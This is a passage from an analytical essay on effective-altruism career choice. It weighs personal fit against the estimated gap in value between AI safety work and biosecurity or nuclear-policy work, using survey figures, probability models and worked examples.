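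The best published figures for W come from employers. For *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) surveyed 25 people at a meeting for leaders of effective altruism's community-building organisations. They asked how much money would compensate an organisation for leaving a post empty, or for hiring its second choice instead of its first. The table divides the average answers by a donation of $20,000 a year. The questions set no length of stay for the hire, so the table gives the ceiling for stays of one year and three years.

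| What the organisation would lose | Average value | Ceiling, one year | Ceiling, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any junior hire | $272,222 | 14 | 4.5 |
| Any senior hire | $1,450,000 | 73 | 24 |
| First choice over second, junior | $88,737 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| First choice over second, senior | $455,278 | 23 | 7.6 |

The ceiling is much lower for someone whose job would otherwise go to a good runner-up. If the runner-up would do nothing of comparable value without the job, a junior worker might do more good by donating $20,000 a year to AI safety once G passes a threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 4.4.

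These values are rough. Individual answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, so a few high answers pull the averages up, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. Respondents were also not told whether to subtract the salary saved by leaving a post empty. The median value of a second-choice junior hire was $95,000, which Moss and Sleegers think may be close to the cost of employing someone. If so, W is near zero for that person after subtracting that cost, and even a modest donation would do more good.

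A typical applicant should probably assume a lower W than these averages. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* points out that an organisation may value a past hire highly because few other people have that person's knowledge or skills.

Jeff Kaufman is a programmer who moved into biosecurity. *donating 80 while it still counts* explains that he tried to donate as much as possible until mid-2022. He now gives a larger share of a smaller income, and the total is much lower. He thinks the change was well worth it because many projects mainly need dedicated people to start them. In effect, he judges that his W exceeds the donations he gave up, though he doesn't put a figure on it.

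### Gaps of a hundred

Carl Shulman, replying to Dickens, doubted that any major longtermist institution believes causes differ in expected value by a factor of 10^30, because causes affect one another too much. If doubling a world economy of $100 trillion a year would shift existential risk even modestly, then anything that affects the economy also affects existential risk, by far more than 10^-30 of what the best work achieves.

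His main objection was that ruling out astronomical gaps still leaves gaps of 100 or 1,000, which he called "where all the action is". Few people have a fit ratio that high, and anyone who did would probably also have something to offer the better cause. Someone 1,000 times as good at relieving homelessness in rich countries as at preventing pandemics would become famous for it, and could use that fame to endorse good work on pandemics. Extreme success in one cause therefore tends to raise a person's fit for others, which limits how large F can get.

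Another commenter, Buck, thought that differences between causes normally far outweigh personal fit, but that fit matters most when choosing between jobs within a cause. Whether this favours fit here depends on whether AI safety and biosecurity count as one cause or two. Brian Tomasik suspects that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most about 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within a field. The staff-based gap between AI safety and biosecurity is 1.8 times, well within his range for a single field. The estimates for nuclear work ran from 2.4 to 1,350, so it is unclear how Buck's rule applies there.

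Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned that poor fit can do harm beyond individual mistakes. If most people in a field are a poor fit but stay because the stakes are high, they will struggle to make progress, become demoralised and put others off joining. This is a good reason to turn down an AI safety job if the fit is poor enough, but it doesn't affect Dickens's argument, because a donor does not need to be good at AI safety research.

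Edo Arad was at first surprised that anyone could find no constructive use for their skills in a whole field, but then reflected that these fields are very small and have little money to support people whose skills they don't urgently need. He added that a field may grow, and that people can learn a great deal if they are willing to wait a decade or two. On current forecasts of AI progress, they could have less than a decade left in which to do useful work.

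### How many people have a high enough fit ratio

Fit overrides the gap for anyone whose F exceeds G, so the share of people in that position depends on how widely F varies. The formula for expected fit gives

ln F = ρσ(z_B − z_A),

where z_A and z_B are the person's scores in the two fields and, as before, ρ is validity and σ is the spread of output. If the two scores are unrelated, ln F follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ρσ√2. With the very unequal output used earlier (σ of 1.28) and a validity of 0.5, that comes to about 0.9.

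Nobody has measured this distribution, so the next table is an illustration. Each cell gives the share of people whose fit ratio is larger than the gap at the top of the column.

| Assumed spread of ln F | G = 1.8 | G = 2 | G = 5 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, output as in the average high-complexity job | 2.5% | 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.6, output as unequal as physicists' citations | 16% | 12% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
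| 0.9, very unequal output | 26% | 22% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1.5, established specialists | 35% | 32% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.9, typical person twice as suited to the other cause | 55% | 50% | 15% | 4% |

The 1.5 for specialists is a guess, meant to reflect years of training that make a person much better at one kind of work. Because the mean is 0, that row describes a group with equal numbers of specialists in AI safety and in the other cause. A group of only virologists would look more like the last row, or be even more extreme.

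With a spread of 0.6, nine people in ten should choose AI safety once the gap reaches about 2.2. The gap must reach about 3.2 with a spread of 0.9, and 6.8 with a spread of 1.5. Before 99 people in 100 should choose it, the gap must reach about 4, 8 or 33, respectively. At a gap of 100, even among specialists only about one in a thousand would do more good in the other cause, which supports Shulman's point that gaps this large are enough to settle most decisions.

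Brewer's claim in *two views on impact* that fit can easily outweigh differences of 1 to 10 times is therefore plausible near the bottom of that range and much less plausible near the top. The claim would be more plausible if people could know how productive they would turn out to be in both fields. If output is very unequal, about 10% of people would then have an F above 10, but only 0.5% can expect one that high from a forecast whose validity is 0.5.

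Changing the assumptions can lower the shares considerably. 80,000 Hours notes that studies of selection methods cover performance only over the next couple of years, so forecasts of a whole career are probably less accurate than those studies suggest. If validity is 0.4, the spread falls from 0.9 to about 0.7. General ability can also narrow the spread, since someone who scores well in one field often scores well in another. A correlation of 0.5 between the two scores would cut the spread from 0.9 to 0.64, close to the second row of the table.

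Having more causes to choose from raises the shares. Suppose a person could work in either of two other causes, each with a gap of 2, and their scores in all three fields are unrelated. With very unequal output, the chance that at least one alternative beats AI safety is about 34%, compared with 22% when there is only one. The second alternative less than doubles the chance because people who are weak at AI safety tend to have a high F in both comparisons.

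### What to do when the gap is uncertain

Nobody knows G as precisely as the single number used so far suggests. William Kiely, another commenter on Dickens's post, asked what happens when a person is unsure which cause is astronomically better. If each cause is equally likely to be the better one and the stakes are equal, their expected values are the same, as in the earlier example of disagreement about causes, so the person should choose the cause that fits them better.

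Kiely went on to a person who is 55% confident that A is a million times better than B and 45% confident of the reverse, and wrote that A is then 100,000 times as cost-effective in expectation. This figure is wrong. Let the better cause be worth a million units and the worse one a single unit, whichever is which. The expected values are

A: 0.55 × 1,000,000 + 0.45 × 1 ≈ 550,000

B: 0.45 × 1,000,000 + 0.55 × 1 ≈ 450,000.

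A is therefore only 1.22 times as good as B. Kiely's 100,000 is the difference between the two expected values, not their ratio. Anyone with a fit ratio above 1.22 should work in B. Kiely argued that such a person might still follow their fit by trading careers with someone who has the opposite views and skills, much as Denise Melchin proposed in *comparative advantage in the talent market*. With a gap of 1.22, most people well suited to B would not need a trade.

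Averaging the ratio directly gives even stranger results. In Kiely's example, A / B averages about 550,000 and B / A averages about 450,000, so each cause appears to be hundreds of thousands of times better than the other. Shiller (2024) explains how this happens in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*. In the original two envelopes problem, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. A person who has picked one reasons that the other is equally likely to hold half or double the amount, which averages to 1.25 times as much, so they should switch. They would have reasoned the same way if they had picked the other envelope. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, "the amount in my envelope" means $20 if switching loses and $10 if it gains, so it cannot serve as a fixed unit.

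Shiller also describes two charities, where a donation to the first does either 10 times as much good as a donation to the second or half as much, with equal probability. If the value of the second charity is fixed, the first is worth 5.25 times as much on average. If the value of the first is fixed, the second is worth 1.05 times as much on average. A donor therefore can't tell which charity is better from the ratios alone, and also has to know which charity's value would change if they learned the true ratio.

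The same problem affects more realistic estimates of G. Suppose G is log-normal with a median of 5 and a log standard deviation of 1.5, so there is about a one in seven chance that it exceeds 24 and a one in seven chance that it is below 1.1. If the value of biosecurity work is fixed at 1, the value of AI safety work equals G, and its average is

5 × e^(1.5² / 2) = 15.

If the value of AI safety work is fixed at 1, biosecurity work is worth 1 / G, which has a median of 0.2 and an average of 0.2 × e^(1.5² / 2) = 0.62. The effective gap is therefore 1 / 0.62, or 1.6. A biologist with an F of 3 should choose AI safety in the first case and biosecurity in the second, even though their beliefs about the ratio are the same in both.

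The two answers differ so much because rare, very high values dominate an average. When biosecurity's value is fixed, those values come from cases where AI safety work turns out to be extraordinarily useful, and the reverse holds when AI safety's value is fixed.

A common unit removes the ambiguity. For work on two existential risks, a natural one is the percentage points of existential risk that a year of typical work removes. The biologist should estimate this for both causes in each scenario they consider possible, average the results for each cause and only then divide. If both values are log-normal, with log standard deviations of a for AI safety and b for biosecurity, the effective gap is

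median G × e^((a² − b²) / 2).

When a and b are equal, the effective gap is the median, 5. It is higher when AI safety's value is more uncertain than biosecurity's, and lower when it is less uncertain.

*Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Dawn, 2022) argues that nearly all longtermists should work on AI. simeon_c and Dawn were more than 75% confident in this claim and thought it depended mainly on how bad biological risks could be. Suppose, for illustration, that G, the value of AI safety work relative to biosecurity work, is 1,000 if they are right and 1.8 if they are wrong, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The average ratio is about 750. But since the doubt is about biology, AI safety work has the same value in both cases, say 1,000 units. Biosecurity work is then worth either 1 unit or 556, which averages to 140, almost all of it from the 25% chance that they are wrong. The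 effective gap is therefore only about 7, far below the average ratio of 750.

When someone is uncertain about what is valuable, rather than about what will happen, there may be no common unit for comparing the options. In Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Tomasik argues that different moral theories use different scales, so combining them requires an arbitrary choice. Shiller is more optimistic about theories that are similar enough, because an outcome that both value equally can fix the scale. For instance, someone unsure how much future generations count could measure everything against saving one life today. The problem is less serious for choosing between AI safety and biosecurity, because most of that dispute is about probabilities and tractability. It is more serious for anyone who also wants to weigh preventing extinction against making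 a surviving civilisation better.

Uncertainty can also favour the second-best cause because of what a person might learn by working on it. MichaelA, another commenter on Dickens's post, thought this applies when a person is better at investigating the second cause than the first, or when other people have studied the first much more thoroughly. A virologist who showed whether engineered pandemics could cause extinction would change G for everybody else.

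### A biologist

For example, a virologist's record might put them at the 95th percentile of candidates for pandemic defence, while they expect to be at the middle of the field in managing research, the AI safety job that would suit them best. If output in both jobs varies as much as physicists' citations do, and the evidence has a validity of 0.5, their expected fit is 1.86 in pandemic defence and 0.91 in AI safety, so F is about 2.05.

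They would need six months to retrain and expect to have four useful years left, which raises the break-even gap to 2.3. The estimated gap, G, is 1.8, based on staff numbers and the middle of Ajeya Cotra's risk estimates. Each year would be worth 1.86 typical years in pandemic defence if they stay and 0.91 × 1.8 × 0.875 = 1.43 if they move (0.875 is the share of the four years left after retraining), so staying does about 30% more good.

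Donating instead would be worse than either job. On the largest funder's grants, a dollar does about 2.3 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity, so donating $20,000 a year to AI safety would do about as much good as donating $46,000 to biosecurity. An experienced virologist's work is probably worth more than $46,000 a year to an employer who could not easily replace them.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the virologist should move |
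|---|---|---|
| Cause gap | 1.8 | Above 2.3 |
| Position among pandemic-defence candidates | 95th percentile | Below about the 85th |
| Validity of the evidence about fit | 0.5 | Below about 0.32 |
| Chance that biological risk is 0.1%, not 2% | 0% | Above about 23% |
| Fit of a runner-up who would otherwise leave the field | No runner-up | Above 0.43 |
| Retraining time | Six months | None, since F exceeds G even without retraining |

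In the fourth row, the virologist gives partial weight to David Thorstad's scepticism about biological risk. If they consider risks of 0.1% and 2% equally likely, the average biological risk is 1.05% and the gap becomes 25 / 1.05 / 6.9, or about 3.5, so they should move. Averaging the two gaps, 1.8 and 36, would give 19, a large overestimate.

Replaceability is probably the easiest input to get wrong. The calculation assumes that both jobs would stay empty if the virologist didn't take them. If a colleague with a fit of 1.4 would take over the pandemic work when the virologist left, but would leave the field if the virologist stayed, then staying adds only 0.46 a year and the virologist should move to AI safety. If the colleague would instead have at least a 70% chance of finding other useful pandemic work that nobody else would have done, the virologist should stay. This is much easier to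 estimate than the chance of human extinction, because the virologist can ask their employer.

### A generalist with equal fit

An operations manager who would be equally good in AI safety and biosecurity has an F of 1, so the choice depends entirely on whether G is above or below 1. G is 1.8 on Cotra's midpoint risks, which favours AI safety, and 0.4 on Toby Ord's estimates, which favours biosecurity.

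If the manager trusts both forecasters equally, the method of averaging can change the answer. The average of the two gaps is 1.1, which slightly favours AI safety. Averaging the risks first gives 17.5% for AI and 2.7% for biology, a ratio of 6.6. Dividing by the staff ratio of 6.9 gives a gap of 0.95, which slightly favours biosecurity. Averaging the risks first is correct, but a 5% difference is far smaller than the error in any of the inputs.

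Moss and Sleegers provide some indirect evidence on the gap between AI and biosecurity. Their respondents thought that on average 26.8% of the effective altruism community's financial resources over the next five years should go to AI and 8.2% to biosecurity, a ratio of 3.3. The largest funder's actual ratio was 5.4 in 2025. If returns are logarithmic and the respondents wanted the last dollar in each cause to do equal good, their answers imply that an extra dollar for AI does about 0.6 times (3.3 / 5.4) as much good as one for biosecurity. But the organisers chose this small group mainly for a discussion of branding and funding, and individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%.

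Tractability can also reverse the choice, as Cotra's advice to generalists assumes. With her risk estimates, the manager should prefer biosecurity if doubling its workforce would remove a share of biological risk at least 1.8 times the share of AI risk that doubling the AI safety workforce would remove.

When G is this close to 1, the jobs on offer matter more than the causes. Suppose the AI safety employer has a runner-up who would leave the field if not hired, while the biosecurity post would stay empty unless the manager took it. At a G of 1.8, the manager should take the biosecurity post if the runner-up would do the AI safety job at least 45% as well as the manager would. An employer with a strong shortlist will usually have someone that good. If the biosecurity post has the runner-up instead, the manager should take the AI safety job.

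A small difference in fit can also decide the choice. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that preventing pandemics mainly requires skills in engineering and building companies. A manager who has built a manufacturing business might have an F of 2, enough to outweigh a gap of 1.8. Someone who has run a policy institute may have an F below 1. Retraining time hardly matters, since Todd thinks people can get into many non-technical AI roles in a couple of months, about 4% of four years.

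### A senior nuclear-policy official

The third person has spent ten years rising through government and now advises ministers on nuclear weapons. Moving to AI policy would mean starting near the bottom. In the same interview, Todd guessed that someone this senior might have 10 to 100 times a new graduate's ability to help. If so, rank matters much more than talent in this decision.

Suppose the official is 1.5 times as well suited to nuclear policy as to AI policy, and their rank lets them achieve 30 times as much in nuclear policy. The break-even gap is then 1.5 × 30, or 45. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. Governments do about $1 billion worth of relevant nuclear work a year. Suppose AI safety receives $4 billion from philanthropists, governments and companies combined, a figure invented for this example. If the two fields are equally tractable,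 the gap G is 100 × (1 / 4), or 25. This is below the break-even gap, so the official should stay in nuclear policy, where they would do 45 / 25, or 1.8, times as much good.

That result no longer holds under a lower estimate of nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.01% instead of Ord's 0.1%, which raises G to 250. Staying would then be justified only if each of the official's next few years were worth more than five typical years for someone of their rank. This might be true if Washington and Moscow were about to reopen arms-control talks and the official had a central part in them.

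The choice is nearly as sensitive to how much seniority multiplies the official's impact. If G is 25, the official should leave when that multiplier is below about 17, and Todd's guess includes values above and below 17. He offered it as a rough impression, so the official should look for specific evidence, such as decisions that would have gone differently without them.

The official has more reason to move if they have many useful years left, because they could become senior again. Suppose they would have a thirtieth of a senior person's impact for their first ten years in AI policy, and then regain their full influence. Over 20 useful years, they would average 52% of a senior person's impact, so the break-even gap would fall from 45 to 2.9, far below 25. If they had only four useful years left, they would spend all four in junior jobs, and the break-even gap would stay at 45.

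The official is unlikely to do the most good by changing jobs to donate to AI safety. If their current work is worth $5 million a year to nuclear charities and another job would let them give $50,000, the ceiling is 100. In the earlier estimates that compared only philanthropic spending, the gap was 2.4 with Ord's risks and 61 with the most pessimistic combination, both below the ceiling. The official can also give to AI safety from their government salary.

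Before accepting a junior AI post, the official should find out whether they could take charge of AI policy at their present rank. 80,000 Hours notes that many people in government have considerable freedom over which policy areas they work on. Such a move would remove the factor of 30, leaving F at only 1.5. The official might be less productive after the move, because some of their past success may have depended on their team. In a study that 80,000 Hours describes, this was true of star investment analysts, who tended to fall in the rankings after another firm hired them. But even if the move halved the official's productivity in AI policy and doubled F to 3, a gap of 25 would still make the AI post much the better choice.
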